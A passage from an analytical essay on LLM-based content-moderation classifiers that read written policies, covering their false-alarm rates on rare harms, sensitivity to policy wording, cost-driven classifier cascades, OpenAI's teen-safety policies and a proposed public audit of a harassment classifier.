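true cases. If 0.09% of messages belong to the category, as with self-harm in OpenAI's 2022 sample, people would have to read more than 150,000 random messages to find that many. Searching for likely cases is quicker, but a search tends to miss the same unusual cases as the classifier.

Classifiers that read a written policy also still produce many false alarms for rare categories. Zentropi reports 91% precision and 94% recall for self-harm. Assuming half of its test posts broke the policy, the same error rates would give a precision of about 1% in traffic where 0.09% of messages break it.

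A policy's wording causes a different kind of error. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, a paper from Spotify, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini sort 2,115 playlist requests under several versions of the same policy. Accuracy was highest with versions that used headings and bullet points and lowest with wordy ones. Two versions, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, were almost equally accurate, at about 79%, but produced different verdicts on some requests. A company that checked only average accuracy would not notice that a change in punctuation had altered which users were blocked.

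Palla and colleagues also found that adding facts and examples to a policy improved accuracy on average, though unevenly across categories. They worry that policy teams will come to prefer rules that models process easily, even when other rules would serve the purpose better. Neumann and colleagues similarly expect that volunteers in online communities may reword their guidelines to suit the software and gradually lose the habit of judging cases themselves. Neither group measured whether this happens, but CoPE's training policies were adapted to suit a model in much the same way.

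A model can also apply the everyday meaning of a word when the policy defines it more narrowly. Zentropi describes its toxicity policy as unusual, and the first CoPE paper limited the term to incivility towards other people in the conversation. GPT-5.4 found every violation of the policy, but 59% of the posts it flagged did not violate it. A model that used a broader, everyday idea of toxicity would make that kind of mistake, although the scores alone can't prove that this was the cause. If it was, a model may enforce a broader rule than the one a company wrote.

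Time and money also limit detection. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches. For biology and self-harm, it therefore runs small, fast classifiers on everything and has Safety Reasoner review only what they flag. Safety Reasoner can't recover cases the classifiers miss. If the classifiers catch 95% of true cases and Safety Reasoner confirms 90% of those, the overall recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%.

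Under this arrangement, adding a category takes more than writing a paragraph of policy. The company has no small classifier for the new category, so it must either train one or run the large model on every message. It could train the small classifier on the large model's labels, but the small classifier would then learn the large model's mistakes.

The objection that these classifiers need too much time and computing power is weakening faster than the others. The first version of CoPE classifies content in under 200 milliseconds and can run on a single graphics card. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) presents classifiers that take category names as input and typically return a result in under 30 milliseconds. However, a short name conveys much less than a full policy, so these faster classifiers work from less detail.

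### What companies did with the new tools

OpenAI's moderation classifier has the same thirteen labels it had before gpt-oss-safeguard came out. The company's separate classifier for child sexual abuse images is not a test of the new approach, because gpt-oss-safeguard reads only text.

New categories appeared in another form. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced six policies that developers can give to gpt-oss-safeguard or a similar model:

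- graphic violent content
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent roleplay
- age-restricted goods and services

The first two subjects are old, but unlike the thirteen labels, the list starts from the people it is meant to protect. The principled view predicts categories like these. A policy for teenagers can leave adults' erotica alone, unlike OpenAI's general sexual label. One of the outside groups that advised OpenAI, everyone.ai, has also written a policy on exclusivity and overreliance, a harm for which OpenAI's classifier still has no label.

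Publishing a policy is easier than enforcing it well. OpenAI calls the six policies a starting point, and its announcement gives no error rates for them. OpenAI also says that even experienced teams struggle to turn a safety goal into a precise rule, so writing a policy may itself take a lot of work. ROOST hosts these policies in a shared library, together with one on terrorist and violent extremist content from the Christchurch Call Foundation. Many small platforms have no tested policies of their own and will probably copy these, as earlier developers copied labels, so platforms could easily keep inheriting harm categories despite the change in technology.

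OpenAI's internal lists may have changed more than its public one. Safety Reasoner sorts model outputs under a detailed taxonomy, and OpenAI says it often launches a model with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. Outsiders can't see those changes, so the unchanged public list is weak evidence that the new tools had little effect.

The lists of categories used in research have grown. Stepanov and Smechov trained Opir on a taxonomy of 996 labels, including 24 specific kinds of safe content. But a longer list is weak evidence that its categories were chosen on principle, because when categories are easy to add, it is also easier to meet outside demands, as Civitai did for payment processors. Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge that censors could also use their model.

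### A test that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from a company deploying a classifier for a category that people label inconsistently, with real consequences for users and a public audit. Harassment would be a good choice. The company would define it by the harm it does, for example as messages that could form part of a campaign against someone, and publish how often trained annotators agreed. Auditors would label a random sample of traffic as well as the flagged messages, so that the audit included cases the classifier missed.

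When annotators often disagree, auditors have no single correct answer to check the classifier against. They could instead compare how often the classifier agrees with a person to how often two people agree with each other. If both figures were about 70%, the classifier would agree with people about as often as another annotator does. Auditors would also need to reword the policy and count how many verdicts changed.

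The detectability view would be much weaker if the company kept its original definition of harassment for a year or two with an acceptable rate of false alarms. If the company instead narrowed harassment to explicit insults because the model could recognise them, detection would still be shaping the category, but through the wording of the policy rather than through training labels.

OpenAI's test for emotional reliance is the closest example so far, because the clinicians who judged such replies shared only a loose standard. However, it checks a model's behavior in difficult conversations before release. A classifier that acted on everyday conversations would also have to distinguish dependence from ordinary affection, and its mistakes would affect people who had done nothing wrong.
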